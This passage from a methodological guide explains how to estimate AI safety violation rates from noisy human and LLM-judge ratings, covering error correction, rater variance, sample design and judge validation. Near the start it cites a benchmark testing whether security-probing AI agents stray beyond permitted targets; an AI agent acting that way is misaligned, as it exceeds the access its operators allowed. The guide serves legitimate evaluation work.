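The evaluator can send the experts more of the flagged responses, where violations are concentrated, but must then correct for the oversampling. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) used this approach in a test of whether AI agents that probe computer systems for security weaknesses stay within the permitted targets. An automated judge screened the agents' logs, and an expert checked 50 that it had flagged and 50 that it had passed. The expert found that 14 of the flagged logs and all 50 of the passed logs were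 acceptable.

In the expert's sample, the judge passed 50 of the 64 acceptable logs, an unweighted specificity of 78%. But flagged logs made up half of that sample and only 27% of all the logs the judge read. Weighting the flagged and passed logs by their real shares gives a specificity of 90.5%. Using 78% instead would have made the correction subtract far too many violations from the count.

The expert found no violations in the 50 passed logs sampled, so the judge's estimated sensitivity was 100%. With so small a sample, up to about 6% of all passed logs could still contain violations (the upper 95% limit), and sensitivity could be as low as about 82%.

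A cheaper method is to plant responses with known answers among the real ones. It works only if the answers are right, the raters don't recognise the planted items, and those items are as hard as the real ones. Suppose the planted safe responses are pancake recipes, and raters pass 99.5% of them but only 95% of the real safe responses. Correcting model A's measured failure rate of 5.85% with a specificity of 0.995 gives 6.0%, so the correction leaves most of the false flags in and slightly raises the estimate.

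Evaluators also need many responses known to be safe. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) unintentionally illustrates this with a survey of pregnant women in East Africa. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 women, or 5.3%. In an earlier validation study, the test had correctly identified 208 of 221 infected people and 31 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected rate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, largely because the validation study included so few uninfected people.

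The corrected rate depends heavily on the results for those 32 uninfected people. It would be 5.7% if all of them had tested negative and −1.0% if 30 had.

The variance formula shows why. Let m be the measured rate among n responses, t the corrected rate, and D = sensitivity + specificity − 1. Then

variance of t = [m(1 − m)/n + t² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/(known unsafe) + (1 − t)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/(known safe)] / D²,

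where "known unsafe" and "known safe" are the numbers of such items used to measure the error rates. When violations are rare, t² is tiny and the sensitivity term almost disappears, while (1 − t)² is close to 1. In the HIV example, the specificity term accounts for about 80% of the variance. Dobi and colleagues set the size of their validation samples by the number of acceptable items for the same reason.

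*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that correcting with known error rates doesn't require annotators to err independently. An evaluator who uses the mean vote can therefore correct it with the raters' average sensitivity and specificity, even if raters share mistakes. An evaluator who uses a majority vote has to measure sensitivity and specificity on the majority verdicts, because calculating them from individual raters' figures would assume independent errors.

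### Why agreement can't replace known answers

Some evaluators skip the known answers and treat high agreement as a sign of accuracy. The earlier counterexample from Resnick and colleagues shows what goes wrong. Here it is for 1,000 items, 900 of which have the right label:

| | Perfect classifier | 80% accurate classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier and label both right | 900 | 800 |
| Only the classifier right | 100 | 0 |
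| Only the label right | 0 | 100 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 100 |
| Agreement with the labels | 90% | 90% |

When there are only two possible labels, a classifier's wrong answer matches a wrong label and counts as agreement. Suppose 90% of the labels on 1,000 items are accurate, and the classifier matches the labels on 900 items. The classifier could be right on every item, or it could be wrong on 200, including all 100 that are mislabeled. Its accuracy is therefore between 80% and 100%, and more data of the same kind would not narrow that range.

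If we assume that a classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the labels' mistakes, we can estimate its accuracy from how often it agrees with labels of known accuracy. For example, 90% agreement with labels that are 90% accurate would imply that the classifier is perfect. Resnick and colleagues consider the assumption of unrelated mistakes generally unsafe. It is just as doubtful when a second human rater who has read the same vague instructions replaces the classifier.

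### Estimating error rates from the votes alone

With three or more raters, there is a well-known method that estimates everyone's error rates without any known answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed it for patient records, where several observers may record the same detail differently. Applied to safety labels, it works roughly like this:

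1. Guess which responses are unsafe, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and estimate each rater's sensitivity and specificity and the share of unsafe responses.
3. Use these estimates to calculate the probability that each response is unsafe, given who flagged it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with the probabilities in place of the guesses, until the numbers settle.

Step 3 can disagree with a majority vote. For model A's raters and a true rate of 1%, a response flagged by two of three raters has only a 26% chance of being unsafe. If all three flag it, the chance is 98%.

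Lewis and Torgerson (2012) explain in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* why three raters (in their case, three diagnostic tests) can be enough. Three yes-or-no votes can form eight patterns, and since the total is fixed, the data supply seven independent counts. This matches the number of unknowns, which are the true rate and each rater's sensitivity and specificity. Two raters supply three counts for five unknowns, which is too few unless they also judge a second set of responses with a different true rate.

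Even with three raters, a second solution fits equally well. In that solution, "safe" and "unsafe" are swapped and every rater is worse than chance. The evaluator has to rule it out by assuming, for example, that a particular rater does better than chance.

The method's bigger assumption is that raters' mistakes are independent once the right answer is fixed. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) argues that this independence essentially requires mistakes to come from slips or inattention rather than from biases related to the content. A panel whose raters tend to misread quoted slurs as unsafe violates the assumption. The method would probably count those responses as unsafe and estimate that the raters are good at detecting unsafe responses, because its only evidence of the right answer is agreement between raters.

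Assuming that the tests are independent can change the result a great deal. Lewis and Torgerson analyse 200 subjects who each took three tests, 44% of which were positive on average. The estimated true rate is 18.3% if the tests are assumed to be independent. It is 36.2% if two of the tests are allowed to be correlated among people who have the disease. They recommend fitting several such models and keeping the one that the data support best. They also cite a rare check against known answers, in which a model of this type estimated a rate of 42% when the true rate was 54%, and also overestimated the tests' accuracy.

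*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the independence assumption because language models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes. The votes then give only a range for the true rate, and the range depends on what the evaluator assumes about accuracy. For model A, assuming a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity between 0.945 and 0.955 would put the true rate between 0.4% and 1.6%.

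The votes are even less informative when violations are rare. If only ten of 1,000 responses are unsafe, three sensitivities must be estimated from those ten. Dawid and Skene's method is a sensible way to decide which raters and responses to review again, but a published correction should use at least some answers that an expert has checked.

### Corrected rates below zero

The Rogan–Gladen estimate is negative whenever the measured rate is lower than the expected rate of false flags. This can happen by chance alone. If raters judge 1,000 of model A's responses, the estimate is negative about 11% of the time, even when the evaluator knows the raters' error rates exactly.

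Corrected rates fall below zero more often when the evaluator has estimated specificity from very few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether the items that language models recommended existed in a catalog. For a film catalog, the specificity estimate came from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

The usual fix is to replace negative estimates with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does for measured rates below 3.2%, the classifier's false positive rate. Readers may then take the zero to mean that there were no violations, but it only means that flags were no more frequent than expected from false positives alone. Averaging many such estimates also gives too high a result, because the negative estimates were raised to zero without any matching reduction in the high ones.

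*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (Flor, Weiß and colleagues, 2020) tested the alternatives on about a million simulated datasets. About 4% of the Rogan–Gladen estimates fell below 0% or above 100%, although that share depends on the settings simulated. A Bayesian estimate can't fall outside that range, because it treats the true rate, sensitivity and specificity as uncertain quantities that all lie between 0 and 1. The Bayesian estimates were also slightly more accurate overall.

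The traditional 95% intervals were a larger problem. They contained the true rate much less than 95% of the time, mostly because they treat the estimated error rates as exact. The Bayesian interval and a newer one by Lang and Reiczigel contained the true rate as often as they should. Flor and colleagues also warn that an impossible estimate can mean that the error rates don't apply to the data, in which case it may be better not to correct until someone has found out why.

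No correction method can recover a failure rate from data that contain no signal of failures. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated judge flagged nothing in one batch of AI agents' conversations, so the correction had no flags to scale up.

Weak raters cause nearly the same problem. Suppose raters catch 10% of methotrexate-style dosing errors and wrongly flag 5% of safe answers. The measured rate is 5.0% for a model that never makes such errors and 5.5% for a model that makes them in a tenth of its answers. The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which here is 0.05, so each percentage point of sampling error in the measured rate becomes 20 points in the corrected rate. If sensitivity and specificity added up to exactly 1, the measured rate would be the same however often the model made errors. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen,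 Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same dependence for automated judges. For the dosing errors, paying a pharmacist is cheaper than collecting enough lay votes.

### Error rates from the wrong items

A rater's sensitivity and specificity can change from one set of responses to another. Lewis and Torgerson make a similar point about medical tests, which can be excellent in one population and poor in another. In a safety evaluation, a rater's error rates depend on how many responses are close to the policy's limits.

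Caldwell and colleagues measured their judge's specificity twice. In the audit it was 90.5%. On an earlier set of 100 logs, which five people had labeled, it was 65.4%. Only 26 of the earlier logs were acceptable according to the majority, and the judge flagged nine of them. One or two annotators had also flagged eight of those nine, so the judge mostly went wrong where people disagreed. (A single expert labeled the audit, so some of the gap may come from a different standard.)

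The corrected violation rates depend heavily on which of the two figures is used. With a specificity of 65.4%, the corrected rate among the logs that the judge read would have been negative for six of the eight AI models in the study. With 90.5%, it was slightly negative for one model, and the researchers set it to zero. They report the uncorrected rates first and treat the corrected ones as a secondary analysis, which is the right order when the correction is so sensitive to the estimate of specificity.

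It is best to measure raters' error rates on a random sample of the responses under evaluation. If some responses count more than others in the violation rate, they should count more in the error rates too. Pinterest weights both rates by views, because mistakes on popular content distort its metric the most.

The results of a recent relabeling study could easily be misused as rater error rates. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, had people relabel prompts from WildGuardMix, a widely used dataset for training safety filters, without showing them the original labels. The new label differed for 27.5% of the prompts, with 15.2% of all prompts changing from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe.

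The 27.5% figure applies to prompts selected for difficulty, not to WildGuardMix as a whole. The researchers trained three classifiers on a tenth of the data, ran them on the rest, and kept only prompts with an average predicted probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. About 70% of the selected prompts were adversarial, meaning that they disguised their purpose. If prompts this difficult made up 5% of a dataset, and relabeling changed 27.5% of them and 2% of the others, it would change 3.3% of the labels overall.

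The new labels aren't a perfect reference either. They came from six university students, whose agreement with one another on a yes-or-no label was κ = 0.55. If the students called about half of the prompts harmful, that κ means they disagreed with each other on between a fifth and a quarter of prompts, nearly as often as they disagreed with the original labels. A filter trained on the new labels did slightly better on other datasets than one trained on the old labels (0.811 against 0.800 on F1, which combines precision and recall), which is some evidence that the new labels are better on average.

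The changes also went in both directions, so the share of harmful prompts rose by only 2.9 percentage points. A dataset can have many disputed labels and still give a nearly correct overall rate. For model A, by contrast, raters judge about 95% of responses correctly, but the measured rate is almost six times too high.

### Objections that look like mistakes

All of these methods can count differences in raters' values as errors. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) found that Dawid and Skene's method treats legitimate disagreement as rater incompetence and puts most of the probability on "unsafe". The paper notes that the algorithm is working as designed, since it looks for a single right answer whether or not one exists.

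Correcting for raters' mistakes can discard their disagreement with the policy, even when the correction uses known answers. Suppose a model gives only lock-picking advice and similar responses, the written policy allows all of it, and 5% of raters object to each response. Experts who apply the policy will mark every response as safe, so the raters' specificity is 95%, the measured violation rate is 5%, and the corrected rate is zero. Zero is the correct rate of policy violations, but the correction also removes every objection, including any from raters who understood the policy and think it is wrong.

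The repeat items in the pilot described earlier can help distinguish raters' mistakes from real objections. If many of the flags are repeated on a second rating, the evaluator should publish both the policy violation rate of zero and the 5% chance that a rater objects to a given response.

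## How many responses and how many raters

Even with raters' mistakes corrected, a violation rate depends on which responses the model happened to give and which raters the evaluator hired. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) complain that statistical tests in AI evaluation nearly always account only for the choice of test items. The choice of raters can matter more than the choice of items in a human-rated safety evaluation.

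### Three parts of the sampling error

Suppose R raters all judge the same N responses, and the evaluator averages their votes. The variance of the violation rate (its standard error squared) is

V_response / N + V_rater / R + V_residual / (N × R).

- V_response measures how much the flag probability varies from one response to another.
- V_rater measures how much raters differ in severity, meaning how far their personal flag rates spread around the average.
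- V_residual covers everything else, including slips and one rater's unusual reaction to one response.

The second part doesn't contain N, so collecting more responses can't shrink it. For example, a harsh rater will be just as harsh when judging 10,000 responses instead of 1,000.

Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, derives a more general formula that also covers raters who judge different numbers of responses. It replaces the R in the second part with an effective number of raters, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each rater's share of the work. If one of ten raters does half of the rating and the other nine split the rest equally, the effective number is only 3.6.

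The formula applies to the mean vote. Majority, any-flag and unanimity rates also have sampling error, and they shift with the size of the panel.

### Three raters and 1,000 responses

Suppose three raters judge the same 1,000 responses and flag 2%, 5% and 8% of them. The violation rate is 5%, and the raters' flag rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.

The textbook formula gives a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) ≈ 0.7 points, which is the most the first and third parts can contribute together. The rater part contributes 3/√3 ≈ 1.7 points, and the total is √(0.69² + 1.73²) ≈ 1.9 points.

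The same calculation for other sample sizes gives these standard errors, in percentage points:

| Responses | 3 raters | 10 raters | 30 raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

With three raters, increasing the number of responses from 1,000 to 10,000 barely helps. Hiring seven more raters to judge the original 1,000 responses helps far more and costs much less.

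A standard error of 1.9 points would normally give a 95% interval of about 1.3% to 8.7%. Even this interval is too narrow, because the standard deviation of 3 points comes from only three people. If personal flag rates follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 1.6 to 19 points. The standard Satterthwaite adjustment replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with about 3.4. The interval then runs from zero to about 11%, which is nearly useless for a release decision. An evaluator who already knows from a large earlier study of the same task how much raters vary can keep the narrower interval.

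The same difficulty appears in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on generalizability theory, the branch of statistics that splits rating error into parts like these. Using simulated scores from three language models, the tutorial estimates the variance in the models' severity at 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

A worse mistake is to treat the 3,000 votes as 3,000 independent observations, which gives a standard error of 0.4 points. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured the effect of this kind of pooling on coding tests, where each AI model attempted 99 problems five times. The pooled intervals were typically about half as wide as they should have been for claims about coding problems in general, and about twice as wide as they needed to be for claims about only those 99 problems.

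So the evaluator has to decide what the rate is meant to describe. If it describes only how these three raters judge the model, the standard error doesn't include the rater part, and 0.7 points is a fair upper limit on it. Reporting the rate this way is legitimate, but few readers are interested only in these three raters' judgments.

### Comparing two models with the same panel

Differences in rater severity largely cancel out when the same people judge both models, as they do when raters choose between two responses. Suppose the three raters flag 2%, 5% and 8% of model A's responses and 5%, 8% and 11% of model B's. Each rater flags B 3 points more often than A, so the only remaining source of error is the sampling of responses, and the standard error of the difference is at most about 1.1 points. If a different panel of three had judged each model, the standard error would be about 2.7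 points, too large to distinguish a 3-point difference from chance.

The cancellation fails if the difference between the two models varies from rater to rater, as it might if one rater dislikes B's blunt tone and another doesn't mind it. If the three raters flag 3%, 8% and 13% of B's responses, the average difference is still 3 points, but the individual differences are 1, 3 and 5 points. The standard error rises to 1.6 points, and the 95% interval includes zero.

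The difference between A's and B's rates can also vary across raters because harsh raters flag proportionally more of everything. If three raters flag 2%, 5% and 8% of A's responses and 4%, 10% and 16% of B's, the differences are 2, 5 and 8 points, but every rater flags B twice as often as A. In that case, the ratio of the two rates is a steadier comparison than the difference.

The best evidence on assigning raters comes from machine translation. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, 2024) collected nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators and used them to simulate many smaller studies. They measured how often a repeat study ranked translation systems in the same order, counting only pairs of systems that the first study had found significantly different. Giving all systems' translations of a document to the same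 rater made rankings much more stable than assigning translations without restriction, and roughly doubled stability for English to German.

The results on dividing the work among raters were mixed. Equal workloads gave more stable rankings for English to German, but very unequal ones did for English to Chinese. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal workloads, and acknowledge that a more stable ranking could be further from the true one. For example, if one person did nearly all the rating in every study, the rankings would repeat well even if that person's judgments were unusual.

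They also weakly recommend standardising scores, which means subtracting each rater's average score and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. This can correct a comparison in which some systems happened to get harsher raters. It can't be used for a violation rate, because it sets every rater's average to zero and so removes the quantity the evaluator wants to measure.

### Spending a fixed number of ratings

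Not every rater has to judge every response. If the raters share the work equally, the same formula holds, except that its third part is divided by the total number of ratings.

Suppose the violation rate is again 5%, and the three variances are 200, 9 and 266 in squared percentage points. (For yes-or-no votes they must add up to 5 × 95 = 475.) The evaluator can afford 3,000 ratings:

| Design | Response part | Rater part | Residual part | Standard error (points) |
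| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 raters all judge the same 1,000 responses | 0.20 | 3.00 | 0.09 | 1.8 |
| 3 raters split 3,000 responses | 0.07 | 3.00 | 0.09 | 1.8 |
| 30 raters all judge the same 100 responses | 2.00 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 1.5 |
| 30 raters share 1,000 responses, three votes on each | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.8 |
| 30 raters split 3,000 responses | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.7 |
| 100 raters split 3,000 responses | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.5 |

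The number of different raters matters a great deal here, but the number of votes per response hardly matters unless collecting more votes leaves the evaluator with very few responses. For a graded violation rate, one rater per response is usually the best use of a fixed number of ratings if the pool of raters is large and the evaluator assigns responses at random.

Riley and colleagues reached the same conclusion about rankings. With a fixed number of ratings, one rating on each document gave more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many documents. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that common designs, such as three workers rating 100 items, are often too small to detect a difference between two systems. It recommends larger studies, with more workers per item in particular. This is compatible with Riley and colleagues' result, because they held the total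 number of ratings constant.

Extra votes on each response become worthwhile when responses are expensive. An AI agent may need hours of computing time to produce one log, for example. For a pool of a given size, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is to use about

√[(cost of a response / cost of a rating) × (V_residual / V_response)]

raters per response. If a response costs 12 times as much as a rating, the variances above give √(12 × 266/200) ≈ 4. If responses cost almost nothing, the answer is one.

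### When one rater per response hides the problem

A design with one rater per response can also hide how uncertain the result is. In the most extreme case, one person judges everything. The severity part of the standard error is then 3 points in the example above, but the data don't show it because there is no other rater to compare that person with. The evaluator will probably report the textbook figure of 0.4 points for 3,000 responses.

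An evaluator with several raters can at least compare their flag rates, but only if each rater received a random share of the responses. If one rater judged all the responses to medical prompts and another judged all the responses to prompts about weapons, a difference between their flag rates could come from the raters or from the model behaving differently on the two topics.

A single vote also can't show whether a response is contested, so the majority and threshold definitions still need several votes per response. An evaluator can keep most of the savings by assigning one rater to most responses and five or ten to a random subset.

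### What the Variance Estimation Toolkit simulates

A series of papers by researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology uses simulation to study how many items and raters an evaluation needs. They use a program called the Variance Estimation Toolkit, which Wein, Homan and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Follow the leader(board) with confidence*. The basic simulation works as follows:

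1. For each test item, the program chooses a distribution of possible human ratings and draws several ratings from it.
2. It draws the answers of model A from the same distribution, so A imitates people perfectly.
3. It draws the answers of model B from a slightly altered distribution, so B is a worse imitation.
4. It scores both models by how closely their answers match the human ratings.
5. It mixes the two models' answers together and repeats the scoring many times, to see how large a gap between the models would appear by chance. This gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the models were equally good.

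Wein and colleagues tested how well a single test set can estimate this p-value. Because they could generate thousands of test sets, each with 1,000 items and five ratings per item, they could also calculate the true p-value. When the models were only slightly different, a method that used just the first rating of each item was off by at least 0.063 with every metric they tried. A method that resampled the items and kept all five ratings was off by only 0.002 with its best metric. Researchers usually call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05, so an error of 0.063 can reverse that conclusion.

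Homan, Korn and colleagues then used the simulator to work out how to spend a rating budget. They found that even five to ten ratings per item are too few for many common metrics, and that up to 100 ratings per item can be worthwhile under a fixed budget.

### "Forest vs Tree"

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) extended this work to labels such as "safe" and "unsafe". They fitted the simulator to real datasets, including DICES-350, D3CODE and a collection of 107,620 social media comments rated for toxicity. They varied the total number of ratings from 100 to 50,000 and the number per item from 1 to 500.

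The table shows the smallest budget at which the simulation found a significant difference when noise made up 30% of model B's label distribution. Accuracy is the share of items on which a model's most common label matches the human plurality. Total variation is the distance between the model's label distribution and the human one. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Dataset | Metric | Total ratings | Best number per item | Items |
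| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DICES-350 | Accuracy | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| | Total variation | 500 | 80 | about 6 |
| Toxicity | Accuracy | 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 |
| | Total variation | 1,000 | 120 | about 8 |
| D3CODE | Accuracy | 2,500 | 2 | 1,250 |
| | Total variation | 1,000 | 140 | about 7 |

The paper concludes that 1,000 ratings or fewer can be enough on every dataset for at least one metric, usually with more than ten raters per item. In their summary for practitioners, *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) say that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few. They also stress that the best design depends on the metric, since more items are better for measuring accuracy and more raters are better for measuring total variation.

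Safety evaluators should be cautious about the last column of the table. If 5% of a model's responses are unsafe, a sample of six contains no unsafe response 74% of the time. Six items are enough in the simulation because the noise affects model B's answers to every item. Two real chatbots may behave identically on nearly all prompts and differ only on a few dangerous ones, and finding those takes many responses.

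The recommendation also depends on the statistic. For total variation, 80 to 140 raters per item gave the lowest p-values, but five to seven gave the narrowest confidence intervals. Pandita, Korn and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one kind of noise and haven't tested their designs on newly collected ratings.

A more basic limit is that all these simulations test which of two models better reproduces human labels. That test suits a content filter or an automated judge. A chatbot evaluation measures how often people flag the chatbot's own responses, so "more than ten raters per item" and "about 1,000 ratings" don't carry over. With the variances from the earlier example, 1,000 ratings would give a standard error of 1.8 points if ten raters all judged the same 100 responses, but 0.7 points if 100 raters judged ten different responses each.

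### Keeping track of who gave each rating

The earlier simulations also treated every rating as if it came from a new person. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by resampling real ratings in two ways.

In the untracked version, the program picks a set of conversations and then draws a new group of raters for each one. In the tracked version, it draws one group of raters and uses their ratings of all the conversations. The tracked version requires a dataset like DICES-350, where every rater judged every conversation.

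At 5,000 ratings, with 40 raters on each of 125 conversations, the p-value for accuracy was 0.019 without tracking and 0.045 with it. The formula for the violation rate helps explain the increase. Without tracking, severity averages out over 5,000 separate draws, as if each rating came from a different person, but with tracking it averages out over only 40. If raters' flag rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, the severity part of the standard error is 0.04 points in the first case and 0.47 in the second.

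Both p-values are below 0.05, so tracking didn't change the conclusion there. It did change the conclusion when model B was a slightly better imitation, with 20% noise instead of 30%. The difference in accuracy was then significant at 25,000 ratings without tracking, but with tracking it wasn't significant even at 50,000, the largest budget in the study.

In the toxicity dataset, by contrast, comments came in batches of 20, and the same five raters judged every comment in a batch. Resampling whole batches with their raters, instead of drawing separately for each comment, raised the required budget from 500 to 2,500 ratings for accuracy and three other metrics, and from 500 to 1,000 for three more. These figures are rough because the researchers tried only a few budgets. Where the budget rose from 500 to 2,500, the true requirement went from between 250 and 500 to between 1,000 and 2,500,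 so the increase could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold.

Resampling also can't create opinions that nobody in the data holds. Drawing 40 raters from a pool of five only repeats the same five people. Pandita, Welty and colleagues acknowledge that oversampling a small pool is a poor substitute for collecting more ratings. Like the earlier simulations, their study doesn't estimate a violation rate. The sizes of its effects therefore don't carry over to violation rates, but its warning about treating repeated raters as new people still applies.

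### A procedure for choosing the sample

The evaluator can plan the sample in five steps, following Kishore's approach of estimating the variances in a pilot and then calculating the precision of possible designs.

1. **Decide on the claim and the precision.** The evaluator states which population the raters stand for and how wide a margin of error is acceptable. For example, they may want to know the rate among adult users to within 2 points, which requires a standard error of about 1 point.

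2. **Run a pilot in which everyone judges everything.** Twenty raters and 100 randomly chosen responses would be a reasonable start. Three raters are too few to measure differences in severity. Extra responses that look dangerous would distort all three variances, so any such responses belong in a separate analysis.

3. **Estimate the three variances.** Standard software for mixed-effects models can do this, even if a few votes are missing. When the table is complete, the calculation is simple enough to do by hand. The residual variance is what remains in the votes after subtracting each rater's average and each response's average and adding back the overall average. (The evaluator squares these remainders, adds them up and divides by 19 × 99.) The other two variances need a correction for this noise:

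   V_rater = variance of the raters' flag rates − V_residual / number of responses

   V_response = variance of the responses' flag shares − V_residual / number of raters

Suppose the variances, in squared percentage points, are 266 for the residual, 11.7 for the raters' flag rates and 213 for the responses' flag shares. Then V_rater is 11.7 − 2.7 = 9 and V_response is 213 − 13 = 200.

4. **Choose the numbers of raters and responses.** With one rater per response, the variance is 9/R + (200 + 266)/N, and it has to be at most 1. Nine raters can't achieve this with any number of responses. Twenty raters can, with about 850 responses. But 20 pilot raters still leave a lot of uncertainty about V_rater, and the true standard deviation of severity could plausibly be 4.4 points instead of 3. Planning for that requires about 35 raters and 1,050 responses. The evaluator should then assign responses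 at random in equal shares, with both models' responses to a prompt going to the same rater if the goal is a comparison.

5. **Calculate the interval by resampling both raters and responses.** This method is called the pigeonhole bootstrap. A program draws as many raters as there were in the evaluation, with replacement, so that it may draw some people twice and others not at all. It does the same for responses and recalculates the violation rate. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) gives the rule for counting votes: if the program draws a rater twice and a response three times, that rater's vote on that response counts six times. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the rates forms the interval.

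Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap gives exactly the right variance for data of this kind. Owen shows that resampling individual votes can badly understate the variance, while resampling raters and responses separately overstates it slightly when there are many of both. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends this result to data with more than two sources of variation, such as raters, responses and days.

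The method is less reliable in two of the designs above, where the Satterthwaite interval is safer. With three raters who flag 2%, 5% and 8%, the method estimates the severity part of the standard error at 1.4 points instead of 1.7, and redrawing the raters cannot produce an average below 2% or above 8%.

With one rater per response, the method instead overstates the standard error. By Owen's formula, it roughly triples the response and residual parts of the variance. For 30 raters who split 3,000 responses, it would give a standard error of about 0.9 points instead of 0.7. The evaluator can avoid this by drawing only the raters and keeping all of each drawn rater's votes. This works because each rater judged a separate random set of responses, so the differences between their flag rates already include the chance differences between those sets.

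## Replacing raters with an automated judge

An LLM judge can label a million responses, which thirty people could not read, at a small fraction of the cost. Before relying on the judge's violation rate, evaluators check the judge on a calibration set, a sample of responses that both people and the judge have labeled. The judge's sensitivity is the share of responses that people flagged that it also flags, and its specificity is the share of responses that people passed that it also passes.

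Both figures treat the human labels as correct. When raters disagree, some of the judge's apparent errors reflect that disagreement rather than mistakes by the judge.

### How a perfect judge can appear to miss 74% of violations

In the earlier population of 1,000 responses, 900 have a flag probability of 0.02, 80 have 0.4 and 20 have 0.9. A judge that exactly reproduces the majority verdict of a very large panel would flag the 20 responses at 0.9 and pass the rest, so it would make no mistakes under the majority definition.

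The evaluator doesn't have a very large panel and scores the judge against one random rater per response. The expected counts are:

| Responses | Flagged by the rater | Also flagged by the judge | Missed by the judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 900 with p = 0.02 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| 80 with p = 0.4 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| 20 with p = 0.9 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Total | 68 | 18 | 50 |

The judge appears to miss 50 of the 68 responses labeled unsafe, or about 74%. A second random rater would miss 57% of them. Scoring the judge against the majority of three raters lowers its apparent miss rate only to 60%.

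Raw agreement is no more useful, though it looks much better. The judge agrees with a random rater on 94.8% of responses, the highest expected score any judge could get here without knowing how individual raters will vote. Two random raters agree on 92.3%, which is lower than the 93.2% a program would get by passing every response.

Raters' mistakes have a similar effect under the standard definition. In the earlier example of model A, raters correctly flagged 90 violations and mistakenly flagged 495 safe responses. A perfectly accurate judge would flag only 90 of those 585 responses, so it would appear to miss 85% of violations.

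The evaluator therefore has to choose a definition of error before collecting the calibration labels. Single votes are enough to estimate the overall error rate under the graded definition, but they shouldn't be used to conclude that the judge was wrong about a particular response.

### When one rater would accept either label

A single rater may also think that "safe" and "unsafe" are both reasonable labels for the lock-picking answer, depending on how they read the policy. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when such a rater has to pick one label. They call this usual format "forced choice". In their alternative, raters select every label that could reasonably apply, which gives a "response set".

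Forced choice and response sets can lead to different verdicts. Suppose 40% of raters choose "unsafe" for the lock answer under forced choice, and 30% of those who choose "safe" would also accept "unsafe". The share who consider "unsafe" reasonable is then 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 58%. With a cutoff of one half, the answer passes under forced choice and fails under response sets.

This affects the choice of judge because people and language models may settle their doubts differently. If people lean towards "unsafe" when both labels seem reasonable and a judge leans towards "safe", they will disagree under forced choice even though they would have selected the same response sets. Guerdan and colleagues compared several ways of measuring agreement, including these:

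| Measure | What it compares |
| --- | --- |
| Hit rate | Whether the judge's most common single choice matches people's most common single choice |
| KL divergence | How far the spread of the judge's single choices is from the spread of people's |
| Mean squared error on response sets | For each label, the share of people who would accept it and the share of the judge's runs that accept it |

The study used 11 rating tasks from existing datasets, covering properties such as toxicity, factual consistency and fluency. Each item had at least three human ratings, and each judge labeled it ten times in each format. The researchers then picked the best judge according to each measure and tested it on two practical jobs, deciding which outputs to block and estimating how common a property was.

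In the published version, which covers nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges selected by forced-choice validation performed as much as 31% worse than those selected with response sets. One of the largest reversals was in the toxicity task, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small second worst under forced choice, but Mistral Small ranked first with response sets.

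The 31% figure depends on an assumption about how often a person who chose one label would also have accepted the other, because the datasets contained only forced choices. For toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained the best judge if nobody who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic", but Mistral Small overtook it once about 30% of those people would have. Among the judges themselves, this rate ranged from 4% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 44% for Mistral Small, so 30% is plausible, but nobody measured it in people. The study shows that the usual validation can pick a bad judge, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

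An evaluator can measure it with fairly little extra data. In the experiments, collecting both formats for 100 items worked almost as well as having response sets for every item. Guerdan and colleagues prefer to remove the ambiguity from the task, for example by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters exactly when to use it. Evaluators can also give human raters and automated judges the same rule for settling doubts, such as "mark ambiguous cases as no violation", which Do and colleagues gave their raters.

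### Error rates that don't fit the results
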